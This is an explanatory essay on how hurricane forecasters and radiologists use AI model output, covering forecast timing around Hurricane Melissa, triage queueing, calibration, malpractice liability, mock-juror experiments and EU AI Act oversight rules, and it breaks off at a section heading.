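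The earliest signal was much vaguer. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, saw signs of a cyclone risk on 13 October, 15 days before landfall. Such a signal is useful to an aid agency checking its stocks, but it doesn't justify evacuating a town.

The call to prepare did not depend on the Category 5 forecast. On 22 October, almost six days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center told people in Jamaica and southwestern Haiti that preparations "should be rushed to completion". Heavy rain and long-lasting wind were dangerous enough to require preparation even at a much lower intensity. When the center first forecast Category 5 on 25 October, it added that there was "very little practical difference" between the effects of a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall, and it repeated the point two days later. Under the cost-loss rule, the probability was already above most people's threshold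 for acting, so a sharper forecast could not make them decide sooner. The Category 5 forecast mattered more to anyone with a higher threshold, such as officials deciding whether a shelter that could survive a weaker hurricane was still safe.

The early call also had a downside. In the 22 October discussion, forecasters wrote that strong winds could begin as early as late Thursday or Friday. A day later they changed this to Friday or Saturday, and by 24 October to late Saturday or Sunday. A shop that closed on Thursday would have lost several days' trade waiting for a storm that barely moved. Since the hurricane was catastrophic when it came, few people would call that a mistake, but a series of such waits before weaker storms might make people slower to respond.

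### Did DeepMind's model cause the earlier call?

NHC staff give the model part of the credit. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin say that AI ensembles and better regional hurricane models have increased forecasters' confidence to issue more aggressive intensity forecasts, and cite Melissa as a strong example. They add that NHC had never before forecast Category 5 for a storm that was only at Category 1. Papin's discussions support the claim about confidence, since he repeatedly mentioned the model's record that season, and from 23 October his intensity forecasts were usually closest to the model's average.

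That shows the model influenced his forecast, but not what he would have forecast without it. The regional physics-based models had also been predicting that Melissa would strengthen rapidly, and on 23 October some predicted a stronger storm than the official forecast did. The first forecast of rapid intensification matched HCCA, which did not include DeepMind's model. Lowry reports that the official forecast soon afterwards was stronger than both. The forecast rose to Category 5 when the observations changed, while DeepMind's ensemble had hardly changed.

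According to Reinhart's slides, NHC's official intensity forecasts for Melissa also had lower errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead, while DeepMind's track forecasts were about as good as NHC's or slightly better. A forecaster who had copied DeepMind's model would probably have done worse on intensity.

Melissa is also a case people remember because the forecast worked. In their full report on the season, Cangialosi and colleagues note that another 2025 storm, Jerry, failed to strengthen as predicted. If AI guidance makes forecasters bolder in general, it may produce more false alarms as well as more successes, and counting both would require many storms. A direct test would have a second forecaster write forecasts for the same storms without seeing the model's output. Nobody can run that test on Melissa now because everyone knows what happened.

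### Why official forecasts move slowly

NHC's official track forecasts change less from one cycle to the next than most guidance does. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in the 2023 to 2025 Atlantic seasons, the official forecasts for four and five days ahead were more accurate and notably more consistent than HCCA and the American, European and British global models. They were about as accurate as the simple consensus, but more consistent.

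When the guidance changes, forecasters usually choose to move the official forecast only part of the way toward it. Papin gave "continuity constraints" as his reason for keeping the intensity forecast of 22 October below the guidance.

Gradual forecast changes help emergency managers because many of their decisions are hard to reverse. A county that sends buses to one town at noon cannot easily move them to another at six. Suppose the guidance shifts 100 miles along the coast and then shifts back in the next cycle. A forecaster who followed it exactly would move the forecast 100 miles and then all the way back. One who always moved halfway towards the latest guidance would move the forecast 50 miles and then back to 25 miles from where it began.

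Changing a forecast gradually can also improve its accuracy. The errors of successive model runs are partly independent, so the previous forecast still contains useful evidence, and blending it with the new guidance works like averaging two models. The comparison with the simple consensus suggests that consistency reduces accuracy only slightly on average. But an average can obscure the few storms in which a sudden change in the guidance was justified.

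In those cases, moving the official forecast gradually delays decisions. For example, three days before landfall, the newer model's track might jump 100 miles and run straight over the port with the 40% threshold. If the jump is right, the true probability of a strike is 47%. An official forecast that moves halfway is still 50 miles off and implies a probability of 39%, so the port stays open. At the next cycle, the forecast is 25 miles off and implies a probability of 45%, so the port closes six hours late. Three days out, it can probably make up the time. If the jump came 24 hours before landfall, six hours would be a quarter of the time left.

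The forecasts for Melissa included such a jump on 23 October, when DeepMind's average track swung southwest. Papin adjusted his track only slightly, and this did little harm, as his forecast for two days later was within about 20 nautical miles of where the storm went. Staying close to the previous forecast may have done more harm to the intensity forecast. Keeping it low on the morning of 22 October could have delayed the call of rapid intensification by one cycle, though this mattered little because landfall was still almost six days away.

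A series of changes in the same direction can be a sign that forecasters are moving too slowly. On 22 October, NHC forecast that Melissa would have winds of 115 knots at 1800 UTC on the 27th. On the next three days it raised that figure to 125, then 135, then 140. If forecasters used all their evidence immediately, the next change would be as likely to be down as up. One storm can't prove that they moved too slowly, because the guidance was also rising and Melissa was becoming better organised. But across the 2025 Atlantic season, the official intensity forecasts for four and five days ahead were too low on average, as they would be if forecasters were too cautious about strong storms.

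Forecasters can limit the damage by stating in the discussion what they have held back. Papin did this on 22 October when he warned of further increases, and again on the 25th when he gave the count of 40 runs out of 50. A reader with a low threshold for acting could use those remarks before the official numbers reflected them.

### Moving urgent scans up the queue

For a radiologist, timing mostly means choosing which scan to open next. Some hospitals use AI software that checks each scan as it arrives and moves suspected emergencies to the top of the list. It commonly looks for bleeding in the brain and clots in the arteries of the lungs. Because a radiologist still writes the report, the software helps the patient only if the radiologist gets to the scan sooner.

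AI triage software speeds up reporting in some cases but not others. Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations*, found that radiologists reported brain bleeds no faster with the software than without it. Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Radiologist Worklist Reprioritization Using Artificial Intelligence*, found that patients with lung clots got their reports sooner with such software because their scans spent less time waiting to be opened.

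Queueing theory helps to explain why results differ. Suppose that scans arrive at random, one radiologist reads them, and a flagged scan goes ahead of all the unflagged ones but doesn't interrupt a reading in progress. Let b be the share of time the radiologist is busy, f the share of time spent on flagged scans, and R the average time a new scan waits for the current reading to finish, counting zero if the radiologist is free. The average waits are:

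without triage = R / (1 − b)

flagged scans = R / (1 − f)

unflagged scans = R / ((1 − f) × (1 − b))

If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and the software flags 10% of scans, b is 0.8 and f is 0.08. Taking R as one unit of time, every scan waits 5 units without triage. With triage, flagged scans wait about 1.1 units and unflagged ones wait 5.4. The software doesn't give the radiologist any more reading time, so the much shorter wait for a few patients is offset by a slightly longer wait for the rest.

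The table turns this into minutes, assuming that every reading takes exactly ten.

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Wait without triage | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 105 minutes |

Triage saves a flagged patient an hour and a half in the busiest department and less than three minutes in the quietest. If the software needs three minutes to analyse a scan, the quiet department gains nothing. Triage also saves less time where staff already put emergency patients first, because those patients' scans have a short wait anyway. These calculated savings depend on radiologists opening the flagged scans first, which they may not do if most flags are false.

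If the software misses an emergency, that scan waits with the unflagged ones. When the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, it waits 1.7 minutes longer than it would without triage, and at 95% it waits ten minutes longer. If the software catches nine brain bleeds in ten, the average wait for all bleeds at 80% still falls from 20 minutes to about 6. But the patient whose bleed is missed is worse off, and the delay could be even longer if the radiologist takes the missing flag as a sign that the scan can wait.

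Flagging more scans would catch more of the missed emergencies, but each flag would give less priority. If the software flagged half of all scans instead of a tenth, flagged scans would wait 6.7 minutes and unflagged scans 33. A hospital should therefore choose the threshold based on its own queue as well as the software's accuracy. It should also measure the time from scan to report for all patients who turn out to have a bleed or a clot, because an average over flagged scans alone would leave out those the software missed, who wait longer.

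### How sure radiologists sound

Radiologists often state their confidence in words such as "probable" or "cannot be excluded", which doctors may interpret differently. Breast radiologists have a more exact scale, BI-RADS, in which category 3 means "probably benign", with at most a 2% chance of cancer. The usual advice is another scan in a few months for category 3, and a biopsy if the chance is above 2%. By the cost-loss rule, setting the threshold at 2% means counting the harm of a biopsy as one-fiftieth of the harm it can prevent by finding a cancer early.

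With a threshold that low, a small shift in stated confidence can change what happens to the patient. If a model's output lowers a radiologist's estimate from 3% to 1%, the patient gets a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy. The shift is an improvement only if the new estimate is more accurate.

In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI changed the probabilities that radiologists stated but did not make them more accurate on average. A doctor reading one of these reports could not have told from the probability whether the AI had helped or misled the radiologist. Accuracy and well-judged confidence can also occur together, as they did among the physicians in Yin and colleagues' experiment who answered before seeing the AI's advice.

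Greater confidence without greater accuracy can do harm. Suppose a radiologist reports an 80% chance of a lung clot for each of 100 patients, and 80 of them have one. With AI, the radiologist reports 95% for the same patients but is no better at telling which of them have a clot. If doctors give a risky clot-dissolving drug only when the probability is above 90%, all 100 patients now get it, including the 20 who have no clot.

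Hospitals could check for this by asking radiologists to record their confidence as a percentage and comparing it with the final diagnosis, as NHC does with its forecasts of cyclone formation. A hundred reports that gave an 80% chance would be enough to reveal a large error, since a well-calibrated radiologist would usually be right in 72 to 88 of them. The hospital would need to count readings with and without AI separately to tell whether the software had changed anything.

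## Who has authority over the result and who answers for errors

People act on the warnings forecasters issue and the reports radiologists sign, and some may be harmed if these are wrong. The people who built the model, those who chose it and the expert who used it may all have contributed to an error. The table separates four roles.

| Role | Hurricane warning in the United States | Mammogram report |
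|---|---|---|
| Supplies the model | Google, the European centre, NOAA and others | A software company, such as Vara |
| Approves its use | NHC, after its own tests | A regulator allows the sale, and a hospital or screening programme decides to use it |
| Issues the result | A hurricane specialist, in NHC's name | The radiologist or radiologists who read the mammogram |
| Bears the consequences | People in the storm's path; NHC has to explain its errors in public | The patient; the radiologist and the hospital may have to pay damages |

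The two fields differ most in whether people harmed by an error have legal recourse. A patient whose radiologist missed a tumour can sue, but a family that loses its house after a poor hurricane forecast usually can't make anyone pay for the forecaster's mistake.

### Why one agency issues hurricane warnings

Hurricane warnings work best when everyone acts on the same one. If two organisations issued conflicting warnings for a town, some families would believe whichever one let them stay at home, and officials would have to defend choosing one over the other. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) therefore agrees on its watches and warnings with other National Weather Service offices before issuing them. US law makes the Commerce Department, which includes NHC, responsible for issuing storm warnings. Private companies may publish their own forecasts, but falsely presenting one as the government's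 is a federal crime.

According to NOAA's announcement of its agreement with Google, NHC remains responsible for official forecasts and warnings. Google also publishes its models' forecasts on a website, Weather Lab, but calls it a research tool and refers visitors to their national weather service for official warnings.

Even with a notice on a website, people can act on the forecasts they see there. Someone might see DeepMind's model predict that a storm will turn away from their town without knowing how much its forecasts can vary from one run to the next, as they did before Hurricane Melissa. A family also needs more than a map of possible tracks to decide whether to leave, because the decision depends on flooding and the local evacuation plan as well as the wind. But hiding the output would keep local forecasters and emergency managers from using it to see the range of possibilities.

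In his National Weather Service interview, Hogsett asks people to focus on the National Hurricane Center's forecast because, over many storms, it is more skilful and consistent than any single model. That argument is now weaker for storm tracks. Cangialosi and colleagues report that in 2025 DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts two to five days ahead in the eastern North Pacific and was slightly better up to three days ahead in the Atlantic.

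The better basis for NHC's authority is therefore that it follows every storm, agrees its warnings with the offices that use them and explains its mistakes afterwards. It can't rely on being the most accurate source at every lead time. If DeepMind's model remains ahead, forecasters can move the official track closer to the model's, and the public will still get a single warning.

### Suing over a forecast

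The leading US case began in November 1980, when two lobster boats, the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, to fish at Georges Bank. The National Weather Service forecast good weather in its broadcasts that day and evening. By late the next morning it was predicting winds of 40 to 50 knots, but the *Sea Fever* was already in winds of more than 70 knots, with waves 30 to 40 feet high. The *Fairwind* sank, and three of its four crew died. The sea swept a fourth victim off the *Sea Fever*.

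The families sued the government for $3.2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths Prompt Suit*. They blamed a weather buoy on Georges Bank. Its wind sensor had been unreliable since September, so the government had stopped sending the wind readings to forecasters, but it had not fixed or replaced the buoy. The trial judge, Joseph Tauro, found the government liable, reasoning that once fishermen had come to rely on the forecasts, the government had to prepare them with due care.

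An appeals court overturned his ruling. Judge Aldrich, who wrote its opinion in *Brown v. United States* (1986), relied on the discretionary-function exception. People can sue the US government for negligence, but not over a choice that the law leaves to an agency's judgement, even if the agency judged badly. Aldrich reasoned that the number of buoys, computers and staff behind a forecast is such a choice, because it depends on how much Congress and the agency decide to spend. He argued that if reliance on a service were enough to create a duty of care, the exception would protect the government only from people who did not use the service.

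The main precedent in the families' favour was a 1955 case about a lighthouse. The Coast Guard had let the light go out while it was still on an official list for sailors, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to take due care to keep it working. Aldrich thought the buoy was different because the Weather Service had only made a prediction and had not told the fishermen that the buoy's wind sensor was working. Forecasts often fail, and he also expected the bill to be "unlimited and intolerable" if even a small share of the people harmed could find an expert to persuade a judge that the government should have done better.

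Another appeals court took a different view in 1985. It held that once the Coast Guard chose to mark a danger with a buoy, it had to mark it adequately. That approach gives injured people a better chance of compensation. Aldrich replied that under such a rule, an agency that can't afford three buoys might decide it is safer to place none.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Brown* in 1987. A U.S. Department of Justice brief lists other rulings with the same result, including one from 2001 about a missing riptide warning. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, gives the danger of over-warning as one reason to leave decisions about warnings to the agency. If the government had to pay for missed storms but not for false alarms, forecasters would have a reason to issue warnings that did more harm than good.

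None of these decisions concerned AI, but their reasoning would probably protect NHC's choice of models and the weight its forecasters give them. The exception might not cover a false statement of fact, such as an advisory reporting that an aircraft had measured winds of 60 knots when it had measured 90. Federal law also shields individual forecasters, because anyone harmed by a federal employee's negligence at work has to sue the government instead. The exception does not cover Google, but someone who sued the company over a free forecast marked as unofficial would probably still have to show that relying on it was reasonable.

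### Public reports and accuracy targets

NHC answers for its errors mainly by publishing them. Each forecast discussion carries the forecaster's name, and after each storm NHC publishes a report that covers how accurate its forecasts were. In their review of the 2025 season, Cangialosi and colleagues report large track errors for Imelda and Fernand, and large intensity errors for Humberto and Jerry.

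Immunity from lawsuits probably makes it easier for NHC to be this open. In 1986 Aldrich thought it reasonable for the government not to announce changes in its forecasting system, because announcing them would expose it to scrutiny that carried a financial penalty. NHC now publishes the list of models in each consensus aid, and it is unlikely to have to pay damages for a mistake it admits.

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 also requires federal agencies to set measurable goals and report whether they met them. Two of these goals are for the National Hurricane Center's average track and intensity errors in Atlantic forecasts 48 hours ahead, and the center missed both in 2025. The track error was 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52, and the intensity error was 13.7 knots against a goal of 10.

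Cangialosi and colleagues blame the intensity result mainly on rapid intensification. The 23 episodes accounted for about 10% of all forecasts, an unusually high share. This explanation is plausible because the season's storms were harder to predict and NHC's skill rose slightly. NHC would have met a goal of matching its skill over the previous five years.

Setting the goal in knots still has merit. A coastal town has to cope with the actual error, however difficult the season, and an agency that could adjust every goal for difficulty would have an excuse for every bad year. The error in knots is a better measure of how far people can rely on the forecast, though the skill figure is more useful for judging the forecasters.

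Public scoring works for hurricanes because the National Hurricane Center makes hundreds of forecasts a year and soon learns the outcomes. But it doesn't compensate anyone for errors. It would also be hard to copy in breast screening, because a radiologist's patients may have only about six interval cancers a year. Radiologists are more likely than forecasters to have to answer for an individual case, sometimes in court.

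### When a patient sues over a missed finding

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient suing a doctor in the United States or Germany has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it and that the breach caused the injury. A breach means falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether the doctor met that standard after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts rely mainly on independent medical experts they appoint.

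A missed cancer is not automatically malpractice. If most careful radiologists would also have called the mammogram normal, the radiologist met the standard of care. And if finding the cancer earlier would not have changed the patient's outcome, the radiologist didn't cause the injury.

AI makes the standard of care harder to define because there is little settled practice to compare a radiologist with. As more hospitals use a model, a patient can more easily argue that a careful radiologist would have used one, or looked again at the place it marked. A radiologist who followed a wrong result could not simply blame the model, since a careful colleague might have spotted the error.

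A radiologist can misuse a model even if a regulator has allowed it to be sold. Most AI imaging tools in the United States reach the market through "510(k)" clearance, in which the developer shows that a tool is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that this clearance does not generally protect a device's maker from lawsuits. In 2008 it held that premarket approval, a stricter process, blocks many such lawsuits.

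A patient who sues the developer under product liability law usually has to show that the product was defective, which takes more than one wrong result. A model that finds 90% of cancers misses the other 10% even when it works as intended. The patient would have a stronger case if the developer had hidden a known weakness, or if the model failed on a scanner the developer claimed it could handle. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In most states, the maker of a medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, which shifts responsibility back to the radiologist.

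*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of the law in the UK and Ireland, reported that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. The law is changing in the European Union, where a 2024 directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. In a European Society of Radiology survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, about 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's errors, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

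### Who signs when AI replaces a reader

If a model replaces the second reader, the remaining radiologist still signs the report but is the only human who read the mammogram, so the patient can hold only one radiologist responsible instead of two. The UK's EDITH trial keeps at least one human reader for every mammogram, so the harder question of who signs when no human has read it does not arise.

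A programme that let a model clear mammograms could ask a radiologist to sign for all of them. At the speed of the radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study, checking every mammogram the model could have cleared would take about 614 hours per 100,000 women screened, which is much of the work that automatic clearing was supposed to save. If the radiologist signed without looking, they would be taking responsibility for images they had never seen.

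It makes more sense for someone to answer for the whole system, including the choice of threshold and the checks on samples of cleared mammograms. The developer could also accept part of the liability. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should carry insurance and accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Liability gives the developer a reason to keep testing the model after selling it. But the programme chooses the threshold and the scanners, so the developer can't reasonably answer for every missed cancer.

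### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so researchers have used mock jurors to study how AI affects verdicts. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, a team including Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird asked ordinary people to judge a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the design. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed, and another of 682 read about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned people in each group to one of five versions of the case. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no, siding with the patient.

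| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When AI had found the abnormality, the share of participants siding with the patient was 17 points higher in the bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than when there was no AI. When AI had missed it too, the share was only 6 points lower in the bleed case and 2 points lower in the cancer case than with no AI, differences small enough to be due to chance.

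Learning the AI's error rates made jurors much more lenient in the bleed case. The effects in the cancer case were only 6 and 7 points, which could be chance because only about 136 people read each version. Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people may assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and are more sympathetic to the radiologist once they know it makes mistakes.

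The effect may also depend on which error rate a lawyer presents. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed. It flags 90 of the bleeds and 90 healthy scans. Half of its flags are false alarms, and about 1% of its "normal" results are wrong, roughly as in the experiment. The patient's lawyer could instead say that the tool catches nine in ten bleeds, a description the experiment did not test. The lawyer could also argue that half the flagged patients have a bleed, which is a strong reason to look carefully.

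Error rates also didn't remove the radiologist's advantage when AI had missed the same thing. In the bleed case, the advantage was 23 points without error rates and 15 with them. In the cancer case, it was 15 points without error rates and 17 with them.

### Reading the scan twice

The researchers published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old patient who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

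Mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient against a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, than against one who interpreted it without AI and then looked again with the AI's feedback. Of the 142 people who read the first version of the case, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read the second. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient. The increase works out to 41%, which is still large.

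This is another reason for radiologists to record a view before they see the model's output. But the experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether jurors cared about the independent first view or the extra look. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading after the AI's result may look like passive deference. That doesn't seem to fit a radiologist who had just overruled the AI, so jurors may have thought that one look was not enough. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether reading twice helps a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

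In both experiments, people read a short written case and gave their opinions individually. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and have to reach a verdict together, which could make the effect of AI larger or smaller. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in court.

### Would medical experts judge differently?

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears where experts, rather than juries, have the most influence. They gave 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a written case about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had given either the standard dose or a different one, and had either followed or rejected an AI system's recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

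Each row of the table shows the average ratings for one dose the doctor gave, with and without the AI's support.

| Who judged, and the dose | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians, nonstandard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |
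| German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, nonstandard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Every group gave a lower rating to the doctor who went against AI, although chance could explain the gap for German physicians judging the standard dose and for German adults judging the nonstandard one. Medical training evidently doesn't remove the effect, since the largest gap in the table was among German physicians, who rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher if AI had recommended it.

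The researchers collected these answers in 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since. Choosing a drug dose also differs from reading a scan. A doctor can defend an unusual dose by explaining the reasons, but it is harder to defend missing a bleed that jurors now know was there.

### How the fear of blame could change a reading

These results give radiologists a selfish reason to go along with an AI flag. Suppose a radiologist thinks only about the risk of losing a lawsuit. By the cost-loss rule, the radiologist should order another test when

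chance of disease > cost of the test to the radiologist / (chance of losing a lawsuit over a miss × cost of losing)

Suppose that, without AI, a radiologist orders another test when the chance of disease is at least 5%. The brain-bleed figures imply that this threshold falls to about 3.9% after an AI flag, because the chance of losing in court rises from 56.3% to 72.9%. The radiologist would then order another test for patients whose chance of disease is between 3.9% and 5%, even if the flag had not changed the radiologist's opinion. If jurors would learn that half the AI's flags are false alarms, the threshold after a flag would be about 5.8%.

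The same calculation suggests that telling jurors how rarely the AI's "normal" results are wrong could make radiologists less careful in other cases, even if it helps jurors judge the case before them more fairly. If this information cuts the radiologist's chance of losing to 34%, the threshold rises to 8.3%, and the radiologist has less reason to look for abnormalities that the AI has not flagged.

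This is only a rough guide, because radiologists also care about their patients and don't know what a jury would decide. But fear of lawsuits is common. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52% of respondents named it as a source of stress. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". He adds that this caution leads to anxiety and unnecessary tests for patients.

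Radiologists sometimes defer to AI for reasons other than fear of blame. In a study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them, even though jurors show little leniency toward a radiologist for making the same mistake as the AI unless the jurors know the AI's error rate. The readers probably trusted the AI or looked less carefully. Changing the law alone would not prevent this automation bias.

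### What the European Union will require

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, which covers most diagnostic imaging software. The rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

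- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

A separate article, 26, requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it doesn't require a radiologist to look at every mammogram. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. So it does not appear to stop a screening programme from replacing its second reader with AI. It is less clear whether someone who supervised automatic clearing without seeing each image would meet the oversight requirement.

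Training radiologists about automation bias may do little on its own to stop them from following a model too readily. Sossavi and colleagues found that radiologists who knew whether an earlier reading came from a person or a model still left about four in five of the errors in that reading uncorrected.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but an EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

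The rules may change again before then. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because medical device law already provides equal protection. The Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical devices and applying the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

According to *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), a system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply unless its developer changes it significantly, although systems for public authorities face a deadline in 2030. Developers often update mammography models, so whether these models must comply will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

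### Blame without control

Oversight rules assume that the person in charge can control the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human often can't, but is held responsible anyway. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

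One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, put the plane into a stall. Public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish argues that automation had made those mistakes more likely, because it gave pilots few chances to practise, yet they still had to take over in an emergency.

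A radiologist can end up in a similar position. The radiologist signs the report, but someone else may have chosen the model and its threshold, the software's marks come without explanations, and there is about a minute to read each mammogram. The mock-juror experiments fit Elish's argument only in part. Participants blamed a radiologist more for rejecting a correct flag, but they were asked only about the radiologist, so the experiments can't show whether jurors would blame the developer or the hospital too little.

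Elish's argument is less convincing for hurricane forecasters. They have many models to compare, help test new ones, and can issue a forecast that differs from all of them. They also don't risk paying damages for an honest mistake.

Supporters of human sign-off argue that a named person has a reason to check the model's work. If nobody had to answer for a report, a busy department might accept every result. Experimental evidence gives this some support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors from relying on it too much when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

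Motivation isn't enough if the expert has no way to find the error. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. What experts are accountable for also matters. They have a reason to check the AI's answer if they expect to be judged on accuracy, but a reason to agree with it if they expect to be punished mainly for disagreeing. Elish and her critics can both be right, because a signature can make a radiologist more careful in one hospital and only provide someone to blame in another.

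### What the person who signs needs

To correct a model's error, a radiologist needs enough time to look, enough information to recognise the error and the power to overrule the model. Suppose a model makes 20 serious errors in a year. The radiologist has time to examine 16 of them properly, has enough information to recognise 8 of those and feels free to overrule the model on 6. Of the 14 errors that get through, 4 are due to a lack of time, 8 to a lack of information and 2 to the radiologist's reluctance to disagree. Threatening the radiologist with more blame would do little about the 12 errors caused by a lack of time or information, and could make the 2 caused by reluctance harder to fix.

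A hospital can make time for second looks by planning its workload around the cases that need them, not just around the average reading. Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC (2026) that interpreting each scan twice takes longer, and leaves each practice to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

The radiologist should have the patient's earlier images and history, and the model's error rates at that hospital. Without these, the radiologist has only the same image that the model got wrong.

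An override button isn't enough to give radiologists the power to depart from an AI model's result. If they must justify every disagreement to a manager but never have to justify agreeing, they will probably disagree less often than the evidence warrants. Some limits are still reasonable, such as the EDITH trial's rule that a single radiologist can't dismiss a very high AI score.

The hospital also needs a record of both the AI's finding and the radiologist's reading. If it keeps only the final report, it can't tell why those 14 errors got through. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently in their image archives. If the AI was right and the archive doesn't also hold the radiologist's reason for rejecting its finding, a jury will see only the correct warning.

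A fuller record would add the radiologist's first view, the software version and, as Pesapane recommends, a short note on each disagreement. The radiologist should write the note at the time, because an explanation written after the diagnosis could look like an excuse.

These records would also correct a bias in the cases that reach court. Suppose a radiologist overrules 100 AI flags in a year and is right about 97 of them. The three patients she was wrong about may sue, but the 97 she spared an unnecessary test have no reason to. The full record would let her show the court those 97 good decisions too. It could also help a patient's lawyer if it showed that the radiologist dismissed nearly every flag without giving a reason. A hospital that wants honest entries should get legal advice on which records a court could order it to hand over.

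NHC already publishes something close to this for hurricanes. When Papin chose not to forecast Category 5 for Melissa, his discussion gave the model's forecast and his reason for departing from it, so anyone can compare the two forecasts with the storm's actual strength.

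## Measuring whether the expert still adds value

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes enough for anyone to check whether its forecasters improved on a model in a particular storm. One storm proves little, though. To find out whether its experts still add value, a weather agency or a hospital has to make the comparison over many cases:

added value = average error of the model alone − average error of the final result

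If a model's forecasts of a storm's position are off by 50 miles on average, and the official forecasts are off by 45, the forecasters have reduced the average error by 5 miles. If the official forecasts have the larger error, the forecasters have made them worse. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, the added value is the number of errors that experts correct by overriding the model minus the number they create, with each error weighted by the harm it does.

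The expert's average error and the model's can be compared fairly only if they cover the same cases. In 2025 the official 48-hour track forecasts for Atlantic storms were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, but DeepMind's model was unavailable for some of those forecasts. When all the main models were available, the average official error was 49.2 nautical miles and DeepMind's was 41.4. Comparing 41.4 with 53.4 would have put DeepMind's lead at 12 nautical miles instead of 7.8.

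### Why the first view matters too

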